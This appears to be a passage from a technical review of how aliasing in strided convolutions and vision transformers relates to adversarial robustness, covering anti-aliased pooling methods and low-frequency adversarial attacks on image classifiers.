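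### How sampling confuses two waves

A convolution with stride s computes an output only at every s-th position, which gives the same result as applying the filter everywhere and then discarding the outputs in between. Average pooling is a strided convolution whose weights are all equal. Max-pooling also skips positions, usually every second one.

Take two waves on a row of eight pixels and keep the samples at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6:

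| Wave | All eight samples | Samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| cos(2πn/8) | 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| cos(2π·5n/8) | 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |

The two waves now have identical samples, so later layers cannot use these samples to tell them apart. This is called aliasing, and it happens whenever two frequencies differ by a multiple of N/s, which is 4 here.

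Keeping every s-th position of a grid with N positions per side leaves N/s positions, which can hold waves of at most N/(2s) cycles. Faster waves reappear as slower ones, an effect called aliasing. A standard ResNet for ImageNet halves its grid five times, from 224 positions per side to 7. The first halving lowers the limit from 112 cycles to 56, and the final grid can hold only three full cycles. A low-pass filter before the sampling step prevents aliasing by removing the fast waves.

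### What happens to the most sensitive directions

Without a stride, the patterns that a linear convolutional layer amplifies most can be single waves. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that with stride s, these patterns are mixtures of waves that become identical after sampling. On an image, the waves in a mixture can differ by multiples of N/s in both frequencies, u and v, so a mixture can contain up to s² frequencies, or four for stride 2.

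For example, when the filter (1, 1, 1) is applied with stride 2 to a row of eight pixels, each output adds an even-numbered pixel to its two neighbours. Each odd-numbered pixel therefore contributes to two outputs, and each even-numbered pixel to only one. The most amplified pattern is 1, 2, 1, 2, repeated along the row, which is a mixture of the constant and the finest stripes. An input of this shape with length 1 produces an output of length 2.24. The best single wave, a constant row, is almost as effective, producing 2.12 from an input of the same length.

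In other layers, a single wave can be much less effective than the best mixture. The squared output of the best mixture is at most the sum of the squared outputs that its s² waves can produce separately, so the best single wave achieves at least 1/s of the mixture's effect, which is half for stride 2. In a whole linear network with a total stride of 32, a mixture can contain 1,024 frequencies, and this lower bound falls to 1/32. Linear theory then gives no strong reason to expect single waves to be close to the most damaging patterns.

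A ResNet averages over its final 7×7 grid, so if it were linear, only waves that downsampling turns into a constant could change its scores. Both frequencies of such a wave are divisible by 7, so a heat map over frequencies would show isolated points seven cells apart. Tsuzuku and Sato instead found that neighbouring frequencies have similar effects, so downsampling alone cannot explain why real networks are fragile to waves.

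### Do trained networks filter before sampling?

A convolutional layer could learn a low-pass filter. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, tested whether a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet does so. They compared the Fourier coefficients before and after sampling at each of the network's seven downsampling points, and counted a coefficient as aliased if a frequency that doesn't belong there contributed more than a tenth of the largest coefficient's size. Roughly half of the coefficients were aliased, usually with several frequencies added together, so the network does not do much filtering.

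But aliasing does not always destroy information. Ribeiro and Schön also trained networks to tell 400 frequencies apart in noisy 32×32 images. ResNets with two downsampling steps did better than fully connected networks, which do not downsample. One ResNet reached 99.2% accuracy even though more than half of its coefficients were aliased. Adding channels helped when the noise was strong, but adding layers did not. Ribeiro and Schön suggested that the channels contain enough redundant information to separate the frequencies again.

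A simple case shows how this can work. If one channel keeps the even-numbered pixels and another keeps the odd-numbered ones, each channel is aliased, but together they contain the whole image. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, give an exact condition for a row of length L and stride d. The layer changes the length of every input by the same factor if and only if its filters' total energy is equal at all frequencies and these aliasing terms are zero for n = 1 to d−1:

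Gₙ[k] = (1/d) · Σⱼ F(wⱼ)[k] · conj( F(wⱼ)[k − nL/d] )

The sum runs over the filters wⱼ, and conj is the complex conjugate. The even and odd channels contribute terms of equal size and opposite sign, which cancel. A layer can thus amplify all patterns equally without removing high frequencies.

Ribeiro and Schön then attacked the ResNet-34 with 100 steps of PGD. The share of aliased coefficients rose only slightly, and they doubted that aliasing was the main weakness the attack exploited. But their measure is not well suited to this question, because half of the coefficients were already aliased. A small perturbation could pass through those without pushing any others over the threshold.

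### Sampling without aliasing

A more direct test is to remove aliasing and see whether the network becomes harder to attack. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) replaced each downsampling step with one that takes the Fourier transform of the feature map, keeps only the lower half of the frequencies along each axis, and transforms the result back onto a grid half as wide. In the eight-pixel example, the slow wave still becomes 1, 0, −1, 0, but the fast wave becomes a row of zeros.

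They tested this FLC pooling in a Preact-ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Ordinary downsampling | FLC pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.1 | 94.7 |
| Same prediction after a shift | 86.5 | 94.5 |
| Accuracy under PGD, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Accuracy under PGD, ℓ2 0.5 | 6.7 | 11.3 |

Aliasing makes a network's output depend on exactly where the image falls on the sampling grid. FLC pooling largely corrected this, making predictions much more consistent when the image moved, but the network still failed on about nine in ten images under very small attacks. Grabinski and colleagues concluded that removing aliasing is not enough to make a network robust.

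FLC pooling cuts off frequencies abruptly, which leaves ripples around edges. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) introduced ASAP pooling, which reduces these ripples by weakening high frequencies gradually before the cut. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds each. Under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the ordinary networks kept 69% to 76% accuracy. Using ASAP changed that accuracy by −0.8 to +2.7 percentage points.

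On ImageNet, ASAP's benefit depended heavily on the attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by ε in a single step. At ε = 1/255, ASAP raised ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM from 36.0% to 57.7%. Under APGD at the same ε, accuracy rose only from 0.07% to 0.67%, and none of the five architectures exceeded 1.4% with either kind of pooling. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from using a weak attack. The comparison is also weakened because the ordinary networks were pretrained ones from PyTorch, while Grabinski and colleagues trained the ASAP networks themselves.

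### Fast adversarial training

FLC pooling had a much larger effect on adversarial training with FGSM. This training takes little compute because it needs only one attack step per image, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes this as a sudden fall in robustness against multi-step attacks such as PGD, to 0% within a few epochs, while robustness against FGSM rises rapidly.

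In 2022, Grabinski and colleagues found that aliasing increased at the same time as this failure. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at the same perturbation size. Blur pooling smooths the feature map slightly before sampling, and wavelet pooling keeps the low-frequency part of a wavelet transform.

| Downsampling | Preact-ResNet-18, clean | Preact-ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, attacked |
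|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 0.0 | 86.7 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.9 | 3.8 | 82.3 | 28.5 |
| Blur pooling | 86.2 | 0.1 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.0 | 5.9 | 92.2 | 0.0 |
| FLC pooling | 84.8 | 36.7 | 84.9 | 38.4 |

A weak attack can't explain these gains, because AutoAttack includes an attack that does not use gradients. But the table mostly shows whether training failed, not how much aliasing harms a network that trained successfully.

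Other results in the same paper suggest that this harm is modest. On CIFAR-100, where ordinary downsampling did not cause a collapse, FLC pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.1% to 15.4%. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary downsampling and PGD training reached 40.4%, compared with 38.4% for one with FLC pooling and FGSM training. (The paper labels both figures as AutoAttack results, but elsewhere it gives 38.4% as the PGD result.) The main advantage of FLC pooling over PGD training was speed, at 34.5 seconds per epoch instead of 115.4.

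In 2023, Grabinski and colleagues repeated FGSM training with three random seeds per network. The table gives accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and its standard deviation.

| Network | Ordinary | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.1 ± 14.9 | 32.2 ± 0.7 | 32.7 ± 0.6 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 23.4 ± 16.4 | 29.7 ± 11.8 | 37.6 ± 0.2 |
| Preact-ResNet-18 | 32.5 ± 0.4 | 33.2 ± 0.2 | 33.2 ± 0.1 |

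This time the ordinary Preact-ResNet-18 did not collapse, and removing aliasing added less than one point. The training schedule differed from the one in 2022, so the earlier collapse depended on more than how the network downsampled. The other two ordinary networks had large standard deviations, as we would expect if two runs succeeded and one fell to nearly zero. The WideResNet with FLC pooling also varied widely, so at least one run probably lost much of its robustness even though its downsampling had no aliasing.

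Other changes can prevent the failure. *SORA* lists random starting points for the attack, adaptive step sizes and regularisation. *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023) reports that its data augmentation prevented the collapse in a WideResNet-40-2. Aliasing may make FGSM training less stable, but it does not seem to be the only cause of failure.

In 2022, Grabinski and colleagues also compared the perturbations that AutoAttack found. Those against the ordinary network trained with FGSM had high-frequency patterns, while those against the FLC network changed the image's overall structure. This difference doesn't show that FLC pooling removes fragility to fine stripes, because only the ordinary network had collapsed, and successful adversarial training moves sensitivity towards low frequencies anyway.

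### Changing the activations as well

ReLU can also cause aliasing, because it creates new frequencies that may be too high for the grid. In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) therefore changed the ReLUs as well as the downsampling steps. They blurred feature maps before sampling and around max-pooling, and computed each ReLU on a grid twice as fine before blurring the result. They also shifted the values in each channel up where necessary, so that about 60% of them passed through the ReLU instead of becoming zero.

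They tested these changes with and without adversarial training, which used PGD under an ℓ∞ limit. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. The numbers 2 and 8 are the paper's own attack strengths, and each corresponds to a different perturbation length in each of the two norms.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 2 | ℓ∞, 8 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ2, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
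| Input blurred once | 90.8 | 29.7 | 0.0 | 30.5 | 0.1 |
| All blocks anti-aliased | 87.4 | 61.7 | 5.7 | 67.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 83.6 | 74.7 | 42.1 | 69.1 | 22.3 |
| Adversarial training, two blocks anti-aliased | 83.0 | 74.2 | 39.5 | 74.6 | 38.3 |

Without adversarial training, the changes helped much more against weak attacks than against stronger ones. With adversarial training, they raised accuracy by 16 points under the stronger ℓ2 attack and lowered it by almost three points under the stronger ℓ∞ attack. The pattern was similar on TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs, where accuracy rose from 26.3% to 47.1% under the ℓ2 attack but fell from 18.8% to 15.5% under the ℓ∞ attack. Anti-aliasing all blocks without adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on TinyImageNet from 66.6% to 48.5%.

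We can't attribute these gains to sampling alone. On ResNet-50, the blurring steps without the shifted ReLU gave much less robustness than the full combination. Shifting the ReLU changes how the network computes even where it does not downsample, and it lets more values through, which brings the network closer to a linear one. Smoothing also accounts for part of the CIFAR-10 result. Under the weaker ℓ∞ attack, blurring the input once gained 18 points, compared with 50 for the full set of changes. On TinyImageNet, the same blur gained almost nothing.

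The attacks may also have been too weak. Under the largest ℓ2 limit, the fully anti-aliased ResNet-50 kept 64.5% accuracy against the one-step attack but only 14.4% against PGD. Gradient masking can occur even in a differentiable network, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argued that it was not a concern because every component of their network is differentiable. They did not run a gradient-free attack, which would have been a useful check on the large ℓ2 gains.

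### Is aliasing the cause?

FLC pooling is the easiest of these interventions to interpret because it changes only the downsampling step and has no trainable parameters. Trainable anti-aliasing filters are harder to interpret. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) points out that one such design adds layers and nonlinear components, so any improvement could come from the network's greater capacity.

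Even FLC pooling removes fine detail along with aliasing, and this smoothing can help by itself. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that after a suitable low-pass filter of width k, the energy of random noise falls at least as fast as 1/k², so doubling the width cuts the energy to about a quarter, whether or not the network then downsamples. An attacker can do better than random noise by choosing low frequencies that survive the filter. Smoothing also doesn't fully explain the FGSM results, because blur and wavelet pooling smooth the feature map too but did not prevent the collapse on CIFAR-10.

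Testing two more networks could separate these explanations. One would move the discarded samples into extra channels, as in the example with even and odd pixels, so that downsampling kept all the information, including fine detail. The other would apply the same low-pass filters as FLC pooling but keep the full grid. If the network with extra channels became more robust and the smoothed one did not, the loss of information through aliasing would be the likely cause.

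Later work has mostly looked at other benefits of anti-aliasing. *UNet-AF* (2026) uses it to make an image-to-image network respond more consistently when its input shifts. *Beware of Aliases* (2024) reports greater adversarial robustness, but in networks that restore damaged images rather than classify them. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) includes a small test on classifiers. Its method shifts fine detail to lower frequencies before sampling, whereas FLC pooling deletes it. On CIFAR-100 with FGSM training, FLC pooling raised accuracy under two attacks from 12.5% to 13.6% and from 6.3% to 6.7%. Adding the new method raised these figures to 14.2% and 7.1%.

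Removing aliasing leaves much of the fragility in place. But none of these experiments attacked a classifier with single waves or limited a perturbation's Fourier norm, so they do not directly test fragility in Fourier directions. ImageNet heat maps suggest that the first downsampling step is not the main problem. In a ResNet, that step aliases only waves above 56 cycles along an axis, and Tsuzuku and Sato found networks relatively robust to high frequencies. Later steps alias lower frequencies, including the middle frequencies to which these networks are sensitive. Comparing heat maps for the same network with ordinary and FLC pooling would show whether aliasing contributes to that sensitivity, but no published study appears to have done this.

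## Do attacks confined to low frequencies work?

Attacks confined to low frequencies might work well because coarse patterns can pass through a network's early downsampling steps without aliasing. On ImageNet they do work, though an attacker who can compute the gradient needs a somewhat larger perturbation than without the restriction. The restriction helps most when the attacker can't compute the gradient or faces a network trained to resist ordinary attacks.

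### The discrete cosine transform

Most of these attacks use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of cosines with fixed positions. For one colour channel X of d×d pixels, the coefficients are

V[j₁, j₂] = N(j₁)·N(j₂) · Σ Σ X[i₁, i₂] · cos(π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d) · cos(π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d)

Both sums run from 0 to d−1. The factor N(j) is √(1/d) for j = 0 and √(2/d) otherwise, which makes the transform preserve length. The index j is the number of half-cycles across the image, so a cosine with j = 3 makes one and a half cycles.

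Attackers prefer the DCT to the Fourier transform for two practical reasons. Its coefficients are real, so an attacker can change each one without also changing a conjugate partner. The DCT also treats the image as mirrored at its edges, whereas the Fourier transform joins opposite edges. If a row brightens steadily from left to right, joining its ends creates a sudden jump, which takes high frequencies to represent.

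The row (0, 1, 2, 3) shows the difference between the Fourier and cosine transforms. Its Fourier coefficients have moduli 3, 1.41, 1 and 1.41, so the highest frequency holds a fifth of the energy outside the constant term. Its cosine coefficients are 3, −2.23, 0 and −0.16, so the lowest nonconstant frequency holds more than 99% of that energy.

When both indices of a two-dimensional DCT pattern are above zero, the pattern is the sum of two sets of stripes with mirrored orientations. Most two-dimensional DCT patterns are therefore not single Fourier directions.

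An attacker can restrict an attack to low frequencies by setting every coefficient to zero except those with small j₁ and j₂. Keeping one eighth of the frequencies along each axis of a 224×224 image leaves 28×28 coefficients per channel. Over three channels, this leaves 2,352 of 150,528 dimensions, or 1/64. The highest-frequency cosine that remains makes 13.5 cycles across the image, so halving the grid three times does not alias it.

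An attacker with access to the gradient takes its DCT, deletes the high-frequency coefficients and transforms the result back into pixels. Without the gradient, the attacker draws random low-frequency coefficients and transforms those back.

### Why a smaller subspace saves queries

Suppose a band contains k coefficients, which together hold a share s of the squared length of the score's gradient g. To first order, a perturbation of length ρ within the band changes the score by

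- about ρ‖g‖·√(s/k) if its direction is random;
- ρ‖g‖·√s if it follows the gradient within the band.

Restricting an attack to low frequencies can help an attacker who uses random noise but hinder one who knows the gradient. For example, if the lowest 1/64 of the coefficients held a quarter of the squared gradient, random noise in that band would have four times the effect of unrestricted noise, but the best attack in the band would have only half the effect of the best unrestricted attack.

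Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested random-noise and gradient-based attacks on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. On 1,000 images, random noise succeeded most often when they kept about one eighth of the frequencies per axis, and least often when they kept all of them. Their gradient-based test used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that alters the prediction. The table gives their mean squared errors as root-mean-square changes per pixel value.

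| Frequencies kept per axis | Dimensions | Change in grey levels | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 1.3 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 2.1 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 3.2 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 3.2 | 56.0% |

When restricted to the lowest eighth of the frequencies on each axis, the attack still succeeded on every image, but its perturbations were about 1.6 times as long as unrestricted ones. In a linear network, this would mean that the low band contained about 40% of the squared gradient and that random noise in the band was about five times as effective as unrestricted noise. These estimates are rough because the network is nonlinear and the table averages over images.

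Guo and colleagues then modified two attacks that only query the model. One, the boundary attack, uses only the predicted label. It starts from a misclassified noise image and repeatedly adds random noise, then moves slightly towards the original photograph, accepting the move only if the image is still misclassified. The low-frequency version draws the added noise from the low band and chooses for each image whether to keep 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 or 1/32 of the frequencies per axis.

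Guo and colleagues found that confining the attack to low frequencies cut the median number of queries needed for success from 4,020 to 1,128. They counted an attack as successful once the root-mean-square change was below about 8 grey levels, an ℓ2 length of 12.3. To reach a smaller average length of about 7, the low-frequency attack needed 2,926 queries on average, compared with 14,217 without the restriction.

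Part of this gain comes from making fewer queries per step rather than from using low frequencies. The original attack makes two queries per step, while the low-frequency version fixes the size of its noise step and makes only one. The median number of steps fell from about 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.6 for queries.

The other attack, natural evolution strategies (NES), also sees the loss. It estimates the gradient at an image z from m random offsets ηᵢ with standard deviation σ:

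gradient ≈ (1/(mσ²)) · Σᵢ loss(z + ηᵢ) · ηᵢ

Guo and colleagues used it to force a randomly chosen wrong class, with each pixel's change limited to 0.03, or about 8 grey levels. Drawing the offsets from the low band cut the median number of queries from 22,389 to 12,444, again a factor of 1.8. The success rate within 100,000 queries rose from 94.7% to 98.6%, and the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation stayed at about 6.9. This comparison is cleaner because only the source of the noise changed. However, the "low" band kept half the frequencies along each axis, up to about 56 cycles.

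Low-frequency noise also worked against two simple defences, JPEG compression and rounding pixel values to 3 bits. The original boundary attack made no progress against either, while the low-frequency version reduced the average perturbation to roughly the success threshold after 30,000 queries.

### Low frequencies or just fewer dimensions?

Any small subspace leaves fewer directions to search, so the gains might not be specific to low frequencies. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested this by comparing attacks restricted to low, middle, high and randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of coefficients in each set.

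The test set was 1,000 ImageNet-style images of 299×299 pixels. The attack was a version of the iterated sign attack that accumulates gradients over several steps. It could change each pixel by at most 16/255, or 32/255 when it aimed for a particular wrong class. The targets were NASNet with ordinary training, an adversarially trained network, and the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Those defences put a preprocessing step, such as a denoiser or random resizing, before a classifier.

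The low band beat the other three sets in every setting, so having fewer dimensions cannot explain its success. Its advantage over an unrestricted attack depended on the target:

| Attack | Low band compared with all frequencies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, direct | Worse |
| Ordinary network, transferred from another ordinary one | No better |
| Adversarially trained, direct, one step | Better |
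| Adversarially trained, direct, ten steps | About the same |
| Adversarially trained, direct, ten steps to a chosen class | Better |
| Competition defences, perturbation made without the preprocessor | Much better |

An unrestricted attacker can also use low-frequency perturbations, so if a low-frequency attack outperforms the unrestricted one against the network whose gradient it uses, the unrestricted search must have missed a better perturbation. The one-step result is therefore evidence about how easy the search is, not about the smallest perturbation that would succeed. When the attacker makes the perturbation on one network and uses it on another, the low-frequency attack can also do better because coarse patterns carry over better.

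This also explains why the two papers got different results. Restricting the attack to low frequencies helped Guo and colleagues against an ordinary network because their attacker was guessing, but it didn't help Sharma and colleagues, whose attacker had the gradient.

Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks worked about as well on defended networks as on ordinary ones. The competition's winning defence, a trained denoiser, gave no protection against them. Sharma and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had mostly reduced vulnerability outside the low band. Yin and colleagues' heat maps showed that adversarial training made networks less robust to low-frequency perturbations. The defences Sharma and colleagues tested date from 2017, so their result does not show how well later ones would work.

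Even an attack with no frequency restriction produces coarser patterns if the target is adversarially trained. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) found more low-frequency energy in perturbations made on an adversarially trained ImageNet model than in those made on an ordinary one.

### The advantage disappears on CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The table gives success rates in per cent. The network misclassified 12.9% of clean images, and the rates probably include those errors.

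| Cosines kept per axis | Direct attack | Transfer from another adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 54.6 | 38.1 |
| 16 | 46.4 | 28.8 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 20.0 |

On CIFAR-10, removing frequencies only weakened the attack. Sharma and colleagues thought that the images were too small to have a varied spectrum. The bands tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also differ greatly in cycles per image. Keeping four cosines per axis on CIFAR-10 leaves 1/64 of the coefficients and allows at most 1.5 cycles per image. The smallest ImageNet band, with 32 cosines per axis, allowed 15.5 cycles, almost everything a CIFAR-10 image can contain. The CIFAR-10 experiment did not test a middle or high band, so it does not show that low frequencies are less effective than others on that dataset.

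### Are low-frequency perturbations harder to see?

At 16/255, people can see the low-frequency perturbations. Sharma and colleagues published examples where patterns with 128 or fewer cosines per axis appear as blotches, although the objects are still easy to recognise. They described the unrestricted perturbations at the same limit as imperceptible. If the attacker wants to stay hidden, comparing the two attacks at equal ε favours the low-frequency one, because it ignores this difference in visibility. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues measured visibility with human observers.

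Guo and colleagues called their low-frequency perturbations imperceptible, but these were smaller than the ones Sharma and colleagues used. Guo's gradient-based attack changed pixels by about 2 grey levels on average, while Sharma's allowed changes of up to 16.

### Band-limited attacks on a vision-language model

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and produces text. They tested the attack on 400 multiple-choice questions about images from the SEED-Bench benchmark. They used PGD with a pixel limit of 8/255 and removed the frequencies outside the chosen band after each step.

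| Frequencies | Attack success rate | Prediction flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.3% | 95.3% |
| Low | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| High | 82.3% | 94.8% |

The success rates for low and high frequencies differ by 13 questions out of 400, too few to say that either band works better.

The paper does not define the flip rate or the success rate. All the values are multiples of 1/400, so both are probably shares of the full set of questions. The flip rate is presumably the share of answers that changed, whether or not they were originally right. The success rate may be the share of answers that were wrong after the attack. It would then be lower than the flip rate because changing a wrong answer sometimes makes it right. The success rate is unlikely to be the share of answers that went from right to wrong, because the model answered only about 62% of the benchmark's questions correctly without any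 attack.

In the same set of experiments, random noise in any band also changed about half of the answers, so an attack might not be needed for much of the 95%. That noise result is suspicious, because Gaussian noise changed only 2.9% of answers in another of the paper's tests, on 100 images from a different data set. Different questions and noise levels might explain some of the gap, but the model or the scoring seems unusually unstable in the frequency experiments.

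The band limits are not exact either. Wani and colleagues filtered the perturbation and then clipped every pixel change to at most 8/255. Clipping flattens the peaks of a wave, which adds other frequencies, although the published spectra show that the bands stayed largely separate. Kouni and colleagues criticise this general approach because a filter in one domain and a size limit in another do not form a clearly defined optimisation problem. They consider it still unclear which frequencies an attack should use.

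### Low-frequency attacks and Fourier sparsity

Adversarial perturbations don't have to be high-frequency. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the gradient-based attack found a small low-frequency perturbation for every ImageNet image they tried. They also observed that unrestricted searches almost always end in high-frequency patterns.

A low-frequency attack reveals little about whether a network relies on few frequencies. For example, two linear predictors can have the same ℓ2 length while one uses a single low-frequency cosine and the other uses all 2,352 cosines equally. A low-band attack with a given ℓ2 limit changes both scores by the same amount, even though the sum of the absolute cosine coefficients is 48 times larger for the second predictor. The linear theory predicts a small sum of Fourier moduli, but the band depends on the data. Natural images are strongest at low frequencies,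 so even a network with no preference for sparsity might rely on those frequencies.

Query counts are an even less direct test of the theory, which concerns the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. On ResNet-50, restricting the attack to low frequencies reduced the number of queries but increased the norm of the smallest perturbation that the gradient-based attack found.

An attack could test how sparse the gradient is in the Fourier basis by choosing coefficients for each image instead of fixing a band in advance. The attacker would keep only the m Fourier coefficients with the largest gradients, and their conjugate partners, and lower m until the attack needed a much larger perturbation to succeed. If convolutional networks have sparser gradients, the attack should work with a smaller m on them than on fully connected networks trained on the same images to the same accuracy.

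## Are vision transformers fragile at different frequencies?

Vision transformers, which replace most convolutions with an operation called attention, often seem to be fragile at lower frequencies than convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations that fool them are coarser, and on ImageNet they are more robust to the fine part of a perturbation. But the networks in these comparisons often differ in training data, augmentation or size as well as architecture. The studies also measure different properties. Attacks on a network can produce coarse perturbations even if the network is no more fragile to them than another, and neither property determines how easy it is to fool overall.

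### What a transformer does to a wave

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and multiplies each patch's pixel values by the same matrix to get a list of numbers called the patch's embedding. It then adds a code for the patch's position. Each attention layer updates every patch's numbers with a weighted average over all the patches, using weights it computes from their contents.

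The patch embedding is a convolution. Multiplying every P×P patch by one matrix gives the same result as moving P×P filters across the image in steps of P pixels. Like other strided convolutions, it causes aliasing. A 224-pixel image has 14 patches of 16 pixels along each side, so waves with 1, 15 and 29 cycles across the image all look like one cycle when sampled once per patch. The waves can still be distinguished because a transformer of the common "base" size computes 768 numbers from the 768 pixel values in each 16×16 colour patch, which is enough to keep all the information.

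Attention layers mix frequencies. Their weights depend on the image, and multiplying a wave by weights that vary from patch to patch creates new frequencies, as ReLU does. The theorem on linear convolutional networks therefore does not apply to transformers. Transformers are still a useful comparison, because if small shared filters cause fragility to fine patterns, a network with few such filters should be less fragile to those patterns.

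### Which frequencies the attacks use

Ortega Caro and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with transformers that used patches of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 pixels. They also built versions with a separate embedding matrix for each patch, which removes the weight sharing. For comparison, they trained a ResNet18 and stopped when its accuracy was near 80%. They attacked the networks with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table gives percentages for the transformers.

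| Patch size | Accuracy, shared embedding | Accuracy, separate embeddings | Attack success, shared | Attack success, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 79.8 | 75.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4×4 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 99.7 | 100 |
| 8×8 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 100 | 99.9 |

Perturbations against every transformer had more low-frequency energy than those against the ResNet18. Separate embeddings shifted the perturbations to even lower frequencies at every patch size. The attack still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images, so the transformers were no harder to fool.

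Stopping the ResNet18 early probably made the difference look smaller, because perturbations against that network move to higher frequencies as training continues. The effect of weight sharing is clearest for 4×4 patches, where the networks with and without it were equally accurate. At the other two sizes, removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by about four points, and lower accuracy alone might make the perturbations coarser.

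Smaller patches produced higher-frequency perturbations. Ortega Caro and colleagues compared this to the effect of smaller filters in convolutional networks, but patch size also changes how many patches the attention layers combine. A 32×32 image has 256 patches of 2×2 pixels but only 16 of 8×8, so filter size may not be the cause of the higher frequencies.

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) found nearly the opposite on ImageNet, using the ℓ2 attack DeepFool on 1,000 images. Perturbations against ViT-B/16, a base-size transformer with 16×16 patches, spread over almost the whole spectrum. Those against a ResNet-50 and BiT, a scaled-up ResNet, were more concentrated at low frequencies.

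Part of the disagreement may come from the attacks. DeepFool follows the gradient, while PGD with a limit on each pixel's change keeps only the gradient's sign, which adds high frequencies. For example, if the gradient on eight pixels is a single slow wave, its sign can be four pluses followed by four minuses, with about 15% of the energy at three times the wave's frequency. This could raise the frequency of all PGD perturbations, but it does not explain why the order of the architectures reversed. Running both attacks on the same networks would show whether the attack or the data set is responsible.

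The spectrum of adversarial perturbations also depends on how the classifier was trained. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) compared PGD perturbations against three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The perturbations had less high-frequency content against the adversarially trained classifier and the one that used a diffusion model's internal features than against the one with ordinary training. The study compared training methods, so it does not show how transformers differ from convolutional networks, but it does imply that a comparison of two architectures can be misleading if their training also differs.

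### Accuracy when only one band remains

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) measured how much damage the low and high frequencies of a perturbation each do. They ran 40 steps of PGD on publicly available ImageNet networks, took the discrete cosine transform of each perturbation, and kept either the 32×32 lowest-frequency coefficients or a 192×192 block of high-frequency ones. The table gives percentage accuracy when each pixel can change by at most 0.003, or about 0.8 grey levels.

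| Network | Clean | Low band | High band | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 60.7 | 24.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 64.3 | 53.1 | 14.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 64.1 | 62.3 | 23.4 |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0 | 81.4 | 29.2 | 8.4 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 20.5 | 7.0 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 31.1 | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 79.0 | 24.4 | 8.1 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 66.3 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

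(For ConvNeXt-S, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, the paper's frequency results list 0.0% in the unfiltered column. That matches its AutoAttack result, so the table here uses the PGD figure of 8.1% that the paper gives elsewhere.)

ViT-B/16 and the ResNet50 each lost about 11 points to the low band. The transformer lost 23 points to the high band, while the ResNet50 lost about 60. So this transformer was about as fragile as the ResNet50 at low frequencies and far less fragile at high ones, though it still lost more to the high band than to the low band. ConvNeXt-S lost only four points to the low band, so convolutional networks also differ from one another.

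These numbers are hard to interpret because Shao and colleagues applied the filter after PGD had finished. High accuracy in a band can mean either that the network is robust there or that PGD put little of its perturbation there. An attack that follows the gradient within one band, as Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency attack did, would measure the fragility more directly. The bands also differ in size, with 1,024 coefficients in one and 36,864 in the other. The two square blocks, 32 and 192 coefficients wide, together span all 224 frequencies along each axis, but they leave out coefficients that are low along one axis and high along the other, so neither band includes fine horizontal or vertical stripes.

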